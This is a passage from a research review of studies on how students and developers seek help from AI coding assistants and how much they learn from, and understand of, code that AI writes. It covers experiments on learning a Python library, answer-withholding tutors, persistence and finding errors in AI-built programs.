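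The null result isn't decisive either. Rinja and colleagues say the model used the proportion of each message type, but its coefficients are so small that they look like effects of single messages. If so, it tested whether students who sent more questions got better grades, not whether students whose messages included a higher share of questions did. The model also left out Delegate, the most common type, so it could easily have missed a difference in how much students delegated.

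A second model used the labels for what messages contained and accounted for about a fifth of the variation in grades. Students tended to get higher grades when explanations made up more of what they received, and lower grades when assignment text made up more of what they sent. Each additional ten percentage points of assignment text went with a grade about 5.6 points lower. But the model had ten predictors, enough that some are likely to look important by chance. After a standard correction for this, the result for explanations would still be significant, but the one for assignment text would not. The share of questions students asked had no significant relationship with their grades, and the estimate was slightly negative.

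The grades are also an imperfect measure of learning, because they combined exams with assignments on which students could use the assistant, and some assignments explicitly encouraged them to. A student who delegated an assignment might get a good mark and learn very little. Grades from the exams alone would better measure what students could do for themselves.

### Is pasting in an error executive?

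The rule for debugging prompts is questionable. Suppose a student writes, "The program crashes on line 12. I think the loop runs one time too many." He has found the likely cause and wants to check it, but his message counts as executive because it reports an error and asks no question. If he had only pasted in the error message and asked, "Why does it crash?", his message would have counted as instrumental, though he had done less of the work.

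People also leave out questions they expect an assistant to infer. Someone who pastes in an error message may want a fix, an explanation or both. About six in seven of the messages containing an error had no question, so the classification of most of them depends on the rule.

This has a limited effect on the totals in this dataset, because there were only 600 Debug prompts. Even if all of them were instrumental, 57% of the prompts would still be executive. The much larger Delegate category has the same weakness, since it includes any message in which a student pasted code or results without a question. A student who pastes a program's output may want to know what it means. The assistant seems to have treated some of these messages as requests for an explanation. Students sent 5,504 Delegate prompts, but only 5,192 of the assistant's replies to prompts of any type contained a ready-made solution.

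Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), at Kyushu University in Japan, divided debugging into finer categories in *AI-Assisted Help-Seeking Trajectories in Programming Education from an SRL-Informed Perspective*. ("SRL" stands for self-regulated learning, in which students plan and monitor their own work.) They analysed 1,290 prompts about particular exercises from 71 beginners who were learning Python with an assistant based on GPT-4o and had used it at least five times.

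Two thirds of these prompts concerned debugging. About half of the debugging prompts asked what an error meant, a third asked the assistant to correct the code, and the rest asked it to check whether the code was right. A student who learns what an error means still has to fix the program, but asking whether the code is right hands the checking to the assistant, even if the student wrote every line. Handing over the checking may matter more for a developer's ability to oversee code than asking the assistant to write it.

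Only 14 of the 1,290 prompts asked for an explanation of code that already worked, as the shop developer does when she questions a fix that has stopped the crash. These beginners may have had little reason to ask, because they could submit their programs as often as they liked and software gave full marks to any program that passed every test, whether or not the student understood it.

### How requests follow one another

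To study how help-seeking develops over a whole exercise, Ma and colleagues grouped the prompts into 635 sessions, each covering one student's work on one task. In 53% of sessions the student sent a single prompt. In another 13% the student sent at least three debugging prompts in a row, and in 9% the student began with a conceptual question and never sent three debugging prompts in a row.

The pattern of requests made no difference to scores on the exercises (*p* = 0.950). The average for each pattern was between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5, and students eventually solved 98% of the exercises they attempted, so there was little variation in scores to explain. But students who sent three or more debugging prompts in a row submitted their code about 12 times on average, compared with about five times for those who sent one prompt and six for those who began with a conceptual question.

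The apparent inefficiency of repeated debugging follows partly from the definitions, since students keep sending prompts and code while they are stuck and stop once they solve the problem. Ma and colleagues found the same difference on easier and harder tasks, but a given student may still have found a given task unusually hard. Beginning with a conceptual question may save time, or students may begin that way because they already have a fair idea of how to solve the problem.

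### Who uses AI for help

Students who want ready-made answers may not be the ones who use AI most. Luik, Naruskov and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reported AI Usage for Learning in Computer Science Education*, surveyed students on a database course at the University of Tartu in Estonia. Of the 345 students enrolled, 236 replied, and the main analysis included about 137. The questionnaire included Karabenick's scales and questions about students' goals and how often they used AI on the course.

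Students who scored higher on instrumental help-seeking used AI more often, even after Luik and colleagues allowed for time spent on the course, prior knowledge and other factors. Students who found asking for help threatening also used AI more, and for a wider range of activities. This fits the idea that an assistant removes the embarrassment of asking. Executive help-seeking, which the researchers call expedient, did not significantly predict how often students used AI.

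The survey doesn't show that instrumental help-seekers use AI more than executive ones do. The estimated effects were 0.26 for instrumental and 0.17 for executive help-seeking, but both are uncertain enough that they could be equal. Both scales were also rather unreliable. They scored 0.66 and 0.67 on a measure of how well answers to related statements agree, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Students with stronger mastery goals, meaning that they wanted to understand the subject and become good at it, used AI less often, although one might have expected them to behave like the instrumental help-seekers.

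How often a student uses AI therefore doesn't reliably show what kind of help she wants. The Tartu students reported how they generally seek help and how often they used AI, but a student who normally asks teachers for hints might still ask an AI assistant to write the whole query.

### Whether better questions cause better results

Two hypothetical students on the Massachusetts course have to write a program that finds the shortest route through a maze. One has programmed for years and asks why her method for estimating the remaining distance gives the wrong route. The other doesn't yet know that the program needs such an estimate, so he pastes in the assignment. She gets the better grade, but what she already knew led to her question and would probably have earned her that grade without the assistant.

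Nelson-Le Gall reviewed research suggesting that this is common. The questions people ask depend on what they already know, and they ask most when they know enough to notice a gap but still need help filling it. Their questions also depend on circumstances. A student who starts an assignment the night before it is due has good reason to paste it into an AI chat, and his late start may hurt his grade whatever he asks.

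A pretest can help separate these explanations. Shih and colleagues had one, and the time students spent thinking about final hints was almost unrelated to their pretest scores. This is only limited evidence that stronger students weren't simply pausing longer, because many students scored near the bottom of the pretest, so it couldn't distinguish well between them. Rinja and colleagues did not include any measure of prior knowledge in their models.

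Another approach is to compare students with themselves. EdSurge's *When Asking for Help Hurts Learning* (2015) describes a study in which Ido Roll and colleagues examined how 38 users of the geometry tutor sought or avoided help on more than 6,000 steps, and what each student then learned. Differences in general ability can't explain a contrast between two steps by the same student. But students tend to ask for help on the steps they find hardest, so the steps with and without help aren't fully comparable. Researchers could make a similar comparison with the Massachusetts chats by checking whether each student did better in exams on topics they had asked about than on topics they had delegated.

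Students' help-seeking habits can change. *Help Helps, but only so Much*, by Aleven, Roll and colleagues, describes a classroom study in which software commented on students' help requests while they worked, and the students began to use help more deliberately. The project also aimed for students to learn more geometry, which more deliberate requests don't guarantee.

An employer who wants developers to stay able to check AI-written code could easily require them to ask the tool for an explanation before accepting a change. This would be a useful safeguard if asking good questions produces understanding. But if good questions mostly reflect understanding that people already have, the developers who most need help will ask the required question, skim the reply and accept the code anyway.

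## Experiments on what people learn when AI writes the code

In two randomized experiments from 2026, people who programmed with an AI assistant learned less than people who worked without one. An older experiment with children showed no such loss, and in school mathematics the loss almost disappeared when the AI gave hints instead of answers. These experiments assigned access to AI at random, but participants chose how to use it, so the results are much weaker evidence about whether executive help-seeking causes the loss than about the effect of access itself.

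### Learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 developers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program can start one job, such as fetching a record from a database, and run others while it waits. Half the developers had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete, correct solutions on request. The other half had only the instructions and web search.

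After a warm-up, the developers had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Afterward, they took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on the seven Trio concepts the tasks involved. They knew the quiz was coming, but the researchers also told them to work as fast as they could, and everyone received the same $150.

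In two pilot studies on another recruitment platform, between a quarter and a third of the comparison group used AI even though they were supposed to work without it, so Shen and Tamkin switched to a platform where they could check screen recordings.

In the main experiment, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic. The difference was 0.738 standard deviations (*p* = 0.010), which puts the average person with AI at about the 23rd percentile of the group without it. With only 26 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be from 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

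The 17-point gap doesn't quite match the other results. Shen and Tamkin report that the averages differed by 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15%. If the AI group scored 50%, the other group scored about 65%, as Anthropic's chart also shows. The 17% can't be a relative drop either, because the AI group scored nearly a quarter lower than the group without AI. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion, but 15 percentage points is the better figure.

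The AI group took about 23 minutes on average and the group without AI about 25, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.391). Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, which used up much of the time it saved them. Four people without AI reached the 35-minute limit before finishing the second task, while everyone with AI completed it. Those four would have taken longer without the limit, so the averages may understate how much time AI saved.

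Of the 52 participants, 29 had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic called the participants "mostly junior". The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. Even people with long experience in Python apparently learned less about a new library when they used AI, although the experiment was too small to show whether their experience slightly reduced the effect.

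### Finding faults and reading code

The two groups differed most on debugging questions and least on code-reading questions. This pattern is tentative because Shen and Tamkin had not planned the comparison, and a 14-question quiz has only a few questions of each type. If the pattern held up, it would matter for code review.

A code-reading question might show several tasks that run at the same time and ask when each one starts and finishes. A debugging question shows code with a fault and asks what is wrong. Suppose the online shop's developer reviews a change that calls an asynchronous function to save a customer's order. In Python, such a call needs the word "await" before it, or the function never runs. She correctly says that the line is there to save the order, but she doesn't notice that "await" is missing, and she approves a change that will make the shop lose the order.

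A reviewer who reads code well but debugs badly can therefore explain a change line by line and still approve a fault in it. Reading well at least lets her notice when the code does something nobody asked for, such as giving unrated products an average of zero.

Shen and Tamkin attribute the debugging gap to how many errors people ran into. The typical person without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical person with AI. Some errors were only mistyped names, but others came from misunderstanding Trio or asynchronous programming, such as leaving out "await". Working out the cause of the resulting warning teaches something that the quiz tested, but people don't get that chance when their AI-written code runs the first time. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers couldn't test it directly because they didn't vary how many errors people ran into.

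### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns in the screen recordings of the people who had AI. They didn't describe these in terms of help-seeking, so the last column of the table is an interpretation.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Time (minutes) | Quiz score | Kind of help-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative AI debugging | Relied on the assistant to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% | Mostly executive |
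| Progressive AI reliance | Asked a question or two, then delegated all the writing | 4 | 22 | 35% | Instrumental, then executive |
| AI delegation | Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% | Executive |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% | Instrumental |
| Hybrid code-explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% | Mixed |
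| Generation-then-comprehension | Had the code written, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% | Instrumental, after taking the full answer |

The 12 people in the three low-scoring patterns averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the three high-scoring patterns averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. These averages do not establish that executive help-seeking caused the whole loss, or that everyone else learned as much as they would have alone.

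That conclusion would be premature, because each pattern contains between two and seven people and nobody was assigned to a pattern. Those who asked only about concepts may already have known more about asynchronous programming. The people who kept asking the assistant to fix their code took longest, which suggests that they were struggling and might have scored badly without AI too. It is also unfair to compare the better half of the AI group with everyone in the group without AI, including those who struggled.

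The four people who handed debugging and checking to AI scored lowest, 15 percentage points below those who had it write all the code. This fits the concern that asking AI whether code is right harms oversight ability more than asking it to write the code. But Shen and Tamkin counted only nine debugging requests in the entire experiment, so these four people averaged at most 2.25 each, which is very little on which to base the difference.

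Some people typed out the assistant's code by hand, which took longer than pasting it but gave them no noticeable advantage on the quiz. Copying a line doesn't require deciding what it should be. An employer who banned pasting would therefore slow developers down without teaching them much.

Some participants regretted how they had used the assistant. One wrote, "I feel like I got lazy." Another had wanted to understand Trio better but knew there wouldn't be time. The instruction to hurry may have pushed people towards executive help, as deadlines do at work.

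Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning further, because people who use a chat assistant at least have to think about what to ask. That seems likely for a developer who never opens the files. A developer who uses the time saved to study the code the agent wrote might learn more, but the experiment included no agent.

### The same gap two days later

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) checked whether such a gap lasts by testing students immediately and again after 48 hours. They gave computer science students at the University of New South Wales 30 minutes to do three introductory exercises in the programming language C. Of the 55 students in the analysis, 29 could use ChatGPT and 26 could use Google with its AI features turned off.

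The students with ChatGPT earned 89% of the marks for their programs, compared with 69% for the others. They then did worse on ten open-ended questions about the work, scoring 0.41 out of 1 compared with 0.53. Two days later, the scores on the same questions were 0.39 and 0.52. Neither group had forgotten much, so the gap arose during the session and remained. But answering the questions the first time was also practice, which may have slowed forgetting in both groups.

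The quiz covered both general programming concepts and details of the students' own programs. The first question asked them to recall a line of code they had submitted. Right after the session, 85% of the students without AI could do this accurately, compared with 48% of those with ChatGPT. Based on the published counts, this question produced almost a quarter of the overall gap. Failing to recall a line that ChatGPT wrote shows poor knowledge of that program, which is a different harm from failing to learn C. Bergh and Vassar did not analyse the general questions separately, so the overall scores are weaker evidence about skill formation than they appear.

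The ChatGPT group also spent less time on the exercises, about 16 minutes compared with 24. The comparison is still fair, since finishing sooner is part of what the tool does, but it doesn't show why the students learned less. The reason may be that ChatGPT did their thinking, or that they spent eight fewer minutes with the material. If it was the time, a developer could make up the loss by using the minutes she saved to read the code.

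Bergh and Vassar noticed that 15 of the ChatGPT users pasted in the exercise and accepted the solution, while 14 wrote the code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. They had not planned for this difference and did not compare the two groups' quiz scores. Such a comparison would have had the same weakness as Shen and Tamkin's six patterns.

One student tried hard to seek instrumental help, asking ChatGPT for questions and hints instead of solutions. But ChatGPT gave bad hints and contradicted itself, the conversation kept repeating itself, and the student ran out of time on the second exercise. The analysis excluded this student because they never attempted the third.

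### Children who learned as much with AI

In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues (2023) found no loss of learning, although the children in their experiment took a lot of executive help. They taught basic Python to 69 children aged 10 to 17 over three weeks. None had programmed by typing code before, though most had used a visual language such as Scratch, in which users build programs by joining blocks. About half could use Codex, an early OpenAI model that turned written descriptions into code.

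Each of the 45 exercises had two parts. The children first wrote a program, and those in the Codex group could have the AI write it. Then all the children had to change a working program to do something new, without AI.

The Codex group scored 80% on writing programs during the training, compared with 44% for the others. They submitted Codex's code unchanged in about half of the exercises where they used it, and a third of their requests copied the exercise text exactly. Yet they did at least as well as the others when changing programs by hand, scoring 66% compared with 58%.

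Nor did the Codex group fall behind in later tests without AI.

| Test without AI | Codex group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Writing programs, next day | 61% | 63% |
| Changing programs, next day | 60% | 59% |
| Writing programs, a week later | 59% | 50% |
| Changing programs, a week later | 48% | 35% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The experiment was small enough to have missed a moderate loss or gain, but it showed no sign of a loss as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found.

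Children who had done well on an initial Scratch test seemed to benefit from Codex. A week after the training, they scored 86% on writing programs, compared with 63% for similar children who hadn't used Codex. Codex made almost no difference for children who had done badly on the test. Kazemitabaar and colleagues suggest that the stronger children could understand the Python that Codex wrote because they already knew ideas such as loops. Worked examples may help beginners in general, but beginners still need to know enough to follow them.

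The most likely reason for the better results is the second part of each exercise. A few minutes after pasting in a program, a child had to work out how it functioned to change it. Kazemitabaar and colleagues accept that the children may have learned Python from these tasks. But they did not run a version of the course without these tasks, and the course differed from the 2026 experiments in other ways. It lasted ten sessions instead of one, and instructors returned incorrect programs with feedback. Children without Codex also saw a full solution whenever they skipped a writing task, so both groups learned partly from finished code. The Codex group also got further through the course, so it had more practice with the later topics.

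A software team could copy this design with little extra work. After accepting the AI's fix for the ratings function, the shop developer would make the next change herself, such as making the page show "not yet rated" when there are no ratings. The company would still get its quick repair, and she would have to understand the function to change it.

### Tutors that withhold the answer

Another option is to stop the AI from giving answers at all. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. They reported the results in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, and the final version appeared in *PNAS* in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

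In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and the students worked on practice problems and then took an exam without any help. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others also had "GPT Base", an ordinary chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4, or "GPT Tutor", which used the same model with instructions to give hints and not reveal the answer.

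Adding the estimated effects to the average for students with only books and notes gives these scores:

| Help during practice | Practice problems | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base improved students' practice scores by about half but lowered their exam scores by 17%. Because the average exam score was low, that drop amounts to about five percentage points, compared with 15 in the Trio experiment. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and made almost no difference to exam scores, so it prevented the harm but didn't help students learn more than they would have from their books.

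GPT Tutor withheld answers, but it may also have done better because its instructions contained the correct solution to each problem and the teachers' notes on common mistakes. GPT Base had neither, and it was right only 51% of the time when the researchers repeatedly asked it "What is the answer?", the students' most common message. Some students may have done badly on the exam because they learned the wrong method from GPT Base.

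Bastani and colleagues think the main cause was that students used GPT Base as a "crutch". They found that students did not do reliably worse on an exam problem when GPT Base tended to use faulty reasoning on the matching practice problem. But in the same analysis, the estimated harm for problems on which GPT Base made no errors is only 3.5 percentage points and not statistically significant. Reliance on answers probably contributed, but the experiment can't cleanly separate its effect from that of wrong answers.

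The students misjudged how much they had learned. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less than other students, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam. Developers who feel they are keeping up with AI-written code could be making the same mistake.

AI help can also improve learning. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) ran an experiment with 334 university students preparing for an exam that offered rewards for good results. Some had only a textbook, some also had an AI tutor, and some could use the tutor only after reading on their own. They found that AI tutoring increased learning without reducing students' reading effort. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, people who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT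 improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help.

These results are compatible with the Trio experiment because the AI had a different role. Students with a textbook and an AI tutor still have to learn the material for the exam, and the tutor has no program to write for them. The ChatGPT experiment also compared AI with no help at all, whereas the Trio developers without AI could search the web and had a task that forced them to work things out. AI seems to help people learn when it explains things while they do the work, and to harm learning when it does the work for them.

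Hints suit a classroom better than a workplace. A company whose product page is crashing needs a fix right away, and a developer who gets only hints can switch to a tool that will write the fix. Shen and Tamkin point to existing learning modes, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode and a similar setting in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. They did not test these modes, and a developer in a hurry can turn them off.

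### Teaching students to ask for less

A teacher can also try to change what students ask the tool, without changing the tool itself. *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming* describes an attempt with 18 students at a Dutch high school. For the first six weeks, the students used a chatbot in their programming lessons without guidance. Those who sent a larger share of executive messages did much worse on the midterm exam, with a correlation of −0.85. The share of instrumental messages had almost no relationship with grades.

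The researchers then explained the two kinds of help-seeking to the class and reviewed each pupil's messages with them. The share of executive messages fell significantly. The average exam grade rose from 7.28 to 7.56 out of 10, an increase that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.083).

Two pupils who shifted toward instrumental help-seeking had opposite results. One, whom the researchers call Mary, stopped pasting in errors and began asking about general methods, and her grade rose from 7.30 to 8.65. Another, Sam, went from 58% executive messages to 64% instrumental ones, but Sam's grade fell from 5.50 to 4.37. Sam may have lacked the basic knowledge needed to use the explanations.

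Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing whether better questions cause better results, but it is still a weak test. The midterm and final exams covered different material, and the researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to the lesson on help-seeking. A comparison class at another school had no midterm, so it can't show how much grades would have risen without the lesson. In that class, the correlation between executive messages and grades was much weaker, at −0.26, and not statistically significant. With 18 pupils, even a useful improvement could have gone undetected.

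Telling a model to withhold solutions evidently doesn't guarantee that it will. The chatbot was already supposed to avoid giving solutions, but before the lesson on help-seeking, the logs often showed pupils hitting an error, asking for a fix and pasting in the code that came back.

### Giving up sooner

Checking code takes persistence as well as knowledge, because some changes are hard to follow. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 adults in the United States that tested whether people give up sooner after using AI. Two were on fractions and one was on reading comprehension.

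In each experiment, some people worked through a series of problems with GPT-5, an OpenAI model, in a sidebar. The researchers had given it the solutions, so people could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems without help. They could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor a wrong answer affected their pay.

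| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group | Solved alone: no AI | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerated the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could solve three without knowing any fractions. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it. When the researchers repeated the experiment, they tested everyone before making the AI available and based the exclusions on that test. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to six, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that AI reduces persistence therefore comes mainly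 from the reading experiment, in which few people in either group skipped anything.

In the repeated fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues also asked people in the AI group how they had used the AI. The 61% who used it mainly for answers later solved 65% of the problems without it. The 27% who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had similar scores on the initial test, which makes this better evidence than the six patterns in the Trio experiment.

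But the remaining 12%, who said they had not used the AI, solved 89%. The people without AI had almost the same experience and solved 77%, so the AI can hardly explain the difference. People who turn down help seem to be better at fractions, or more determined, in ways that three easy questions at the start didn't reveal. This hidden difference is about as large as the gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers, and could account for much of that gap.

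If using AI does make people less persistent, a reviewer who uses it would inspect less code, even if she could still recognise every error she saw. The experiments can't show how large this effect would be at work. Participants lost nothing by skipping a problem, whereas a developer may have to answer for the code she approves. The researchers also tested people immediately after removing the AI, so the effect might have worn off within an hour.

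These fractions experiments come closest to measuring the loss of an existing skill, because most adults learned fractions at school. But 15 minutes with AI is very unlikely to have erased that knowledge, and people who had just solved a dozen problems themselves had the advantage of being warmed up. In the programming experiments, the skill was mostly new to everyone. The Trio developers who had AI scored lower because they learned less about Trio in half an hour, and nobody measured whether their Python got worse. None of these experiments tested whether a developer who already knows Trio well would lose that knowledge after delegating to an agent for a year.

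## Experiments on how well people know the code AI wrote for them

People know a program less well if an AI tool wrote it for them than if they wrote it themselves. The loss was modest in the most direct test, where participants found 80% of the errors that researchers had planted in code they had built with a chat assistant, and 88.5% of those in code they had written by hand. An experiment with a coding agent found a larger loss, and two smaller studies found no clear loss. All four studies tested knowledge of particular programs, so they are weak evidence about people's general ability to judge code.

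### Cognitive debt

In 1992, the programmer Ward Cunningham compared releasing immature code to borrowing money, because the team gets something working sooner but the code's flaws slow down later work. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) extends the comparison to what people know, using "cognitive debt" for the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its software. People form a mental picture of code as they write it, but they may not form one when they accept generated code, so a team can have code that works perfectly but that none of its members can explain.

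Tavantzis and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, reviewed 76 sources by software practitioners. They define cognitive debt as the gap between how well a person or team understands some software and how well they need to understand it for present or future work. The practitioners said this gap made software harder to maintain and left knowledge scattered across a team. They also thought AI could help close the gap, presumably because a tool that writes code can also explain it.

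By this definition, the size of the debt depends on the task. The online shop's developer, who accepted a fix to the ratings function without reading it, has no debt if she only wants to change the colour of the stars. She does have one if she has to change how the shop sorts its products, because she then needs to know that the function returns zero for a product with no ratings.

Developers had cognitive debt before AI, such as when they took over a colleague's program or returned to their own code after two years. With AI, they can also have it for code they have just finished.

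Some researchers also use "cognitive debt" for a decline in people's own thinking. Kosmyna and colleagues introduced the term in a 2025 study of essay writing with ChatGPT, where they meant something closer to weaker mental engagement. Using one term for both hides the difference between not knowing a program and losing a skill. If the shop developer moves to another company, it will no longer matter that she doesn't understand the ratings function, but a lost skill would still affect her review of every program.

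### Searching for errors in one's own program

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, found that none of the 95 experiments in an earlier review of code comprehension research tested how well people know code they produced themselves. They ran such an experiment at the University of Rostock with 35 students, academics and professional developers who knew at least basic Java.

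The three small tasks were removing the line break at the end of a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating an invoice from the type of customer and the size of the order. Each participant wrote one program by hand and one with a chat assistant, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied the order and which task went with which condition. Because each participant worked in all three conditions, differences in ability between groups of people can't explain the results.

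The assistant ran Alibaba's Qwen3-32B model with its reasoning mode turned off. It could solve all three tasks if people gave it enough context. But it failed all ten times when the researchers gave it only the description of the grade calculator, so participants couldn't always get a working solution by pasting in the task description.

Participants didn't know that the study was about understanding. Once their programs had passed the researchers' tests, the researchers planted errors in them by changing a number by one, reversing a condition or swapping a plus for a minus. They put four errors in each program a participant had produced and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants then had to find the errors by reading the code, without running it.

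| | Written by hand | Built with the assistant | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Time per error found, allowing for skill, task and order | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Share of marked lines that contained no planted error | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Finding an error took 2.7 times as long in unseen code as in handwritten code. (Oertel and colleagues reverse this comparison in one sentence, but their figures clearly support the direction given here.) People therefore learned a good deal about a program by building it with the assistant, though less than they would have by writing it themselves.

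The evidence for the gap between handwritten and AI-built code is much weaker. Participants found 124 of 140 errors in the handwritten programs and 112 of 140 in those built with the assistant, a difference of 12 errors among 35 people. The researchers' statistical test used the time per error, which was 21.7% shorter for handwritten code (*p* = 0.043). The true reduction could plausibly be from 1% to 38%.

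The assistant also saved participants far more time than they later lost to this debt. Programming took about 14.5 minutes with the assistant and 24.7 minutes without it, while searching the AI-built program took only half a minute longer than searching the other one. Participants could have spent several of the ten minutes they saved reading the code and still finished sooner than without the assistant. Few seem to have done so. Screen recordings showed no obvious difference in how people checked the two programs, and ten participants said in interviews that they had checked the AI's code only superficially.

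### How much of the gap was memory

For each error found, the researchers asked participants whether they had remembered the original code or found the error some other way. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in handwritten code and 34% of those they found in AI-built code, as the generation effect would predict.

Memory may explain most of the gap. Leaving out the errors they found from memory, participants found about 76% of the remaining errors in handwritten code and about 72% in AI-built code. This calculation is rough because it relies on averages and on participants' own accounts of how they found each error. Still, it suggests that they could reason about the AI's code almost as well as about their own, but remembered less of it.

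People who remember code can spot planted errors by comparing the code with what they remember, but they can't find an AI tool's own mistakes this way, because those mistakes were in the original. Someone who remembers writing "greater than" will notice if a researcher has changed it to "less than". A developer who perfectly remembers the AI-written line that returns zero for unrated products still has to realise that it is wrong. The Rostock result is therefore more relevant to catching unwanted changes in code that a developer already knows than to judging new code from an AI.

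In an unplanned analysis, Oertel and colleagues looked at how participants had used the assistant. Participants took longer to find errors if more of their final program came from the assistant's replies or if they had pasted more of the task description into their prompts, and they were especially slow if they had done both. Pasting in the task is one of the clearest signs of executive help-seeking, so this fits the idea that people who ask for the answer learn less about it. But people who struggled with a task may also have pasted in more of it, and they would probably have been slow to find errors anyway.

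### A coding agent compared with a limited chatbot

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 54 computer science students at two US colleges knew their code after working with a coding agent, which nobody in the Rostock experiment used. The students had up to 50 minutes to build a web game called "zic-zac-zoe". It resembles noughts and crosses, but the board has 25 squares, each player places two symbols per turn, and a player wins by filling a row or column.

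Half the students had an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which edited their files, summarised its changes and let them accept or reject each one. The other half had a chatbot that used the same model but couldn't see their code. The researchers had told it to refuse requests to write parts of the game or fix errors, and to offer only generic snippets a few lines long. The experiment therefore compared an AI that writes the program with one that answers questions about the programming language, and had no group without AI.

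The students with the agent finished sooner and built more accurate games. All the students then answered multiple-choice questions about their own code, and another OpenAI model had tailored these questions to each student's program. The students could not see their code while answering, except for short extracts in some questions.

| What the questions asked | Agent | Limited chatbot |
|---|---|---|
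| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this code changed in a certain way? | 74% | 75% |

Across the four types, agent users averaged about 67% and chatbot users about 84%. On the second type, where guessing would score 50%, agent users could barely tell their own code from an imitation. The groups differed more on JavaScript, which contained most of the game's logic, than on the files for the page's structure and appearance.

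The two groups did equally well on the questions about changes, which are the closest to what a reviewer has to work out. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions were too easy, or that agent users still understood how the website behaved. Both groups got about a quarter of the questions wrong, so they can't have been very easy. But the questions included the relevant code, and someone who knows JavaScript can often work out the effect of a change in a program they have never seen.

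Agent users did much worse on the questions about purpose, even though those questions also showed the code. Some of the gap may come from the agent writing more complicated code, and not from how well the students had studied it. The agent group's JavaScript files averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for the chatbot group, partly because agent users completed more of the requirements. A function that redraws the board and also announces the winner has a less obvious main purpose than one that only redraws the board.

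### Extending the program without the agent

The students then had 20 minutes to add three features to their games: a win for taking all four corners, different colours for the two players' symbols, and a reset button. Everyone could use only the limited chatbot. Just 16% said they had expected such a task.

Agent users scored about four percentage points higher, but the true difference could be anything from 16 points lower to 24 points higher. Balepur and colleagues explain this with two opposing effects. Their statistical model estimates that starting with a better program raised agent users' scores by about 18 points, while understanding the program less well lowered them by about 20.

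This explanation is reasonable but unproven. The researchers didn't randomly vary how well students understood their code, so the comprehension scores may partly reflect abilities they didn't measure. The evidence is clearer that students who lost the agent did not do noticeably worse than the others, at least during 20 minutes of work on a small game. In a job, a developer who knows the code less well but starts with a better program might also do as well as her colleagues. But the better starting program would help her little if she had to decide whether it was safe to release, because she couldn't assume it was good.

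### Background skill and reviewing habits

Before the experiment, the students took a 12-question quiz on web programming. Among students who used the chatbot, those who did well on the quiz built more accurate games. With the agent, novices built games as accurate as those of more skilled students, so a teacher or employer who saw only the finished games couldn't have told the two groups apart.

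Quiz scores did predict comprehension in both groups. Among agent users, a quiz score ten percentage points higher was associated with a comprehension score about five points higher. More skilled students can probably understand more of the agent's code quickly, much as the stronger children in the Codex experiment seemed to learn more from generated Python.

Six of the students using the agent at least sometimes let edits through automatically by sending the next prompt without responding to the last change, and averaged 61.5% on comprehension. Seven who at least sometimes accepted changes file by file averaged 77.7%. This second group had also scored 11 points higher on the quiz, which would account for five or six points of the 16-point gap in comprehension. Closer reading could explain the rest, but with so few students, so could chance. Even the students who accepted changes file by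 file averaged lower than the chatbot users.

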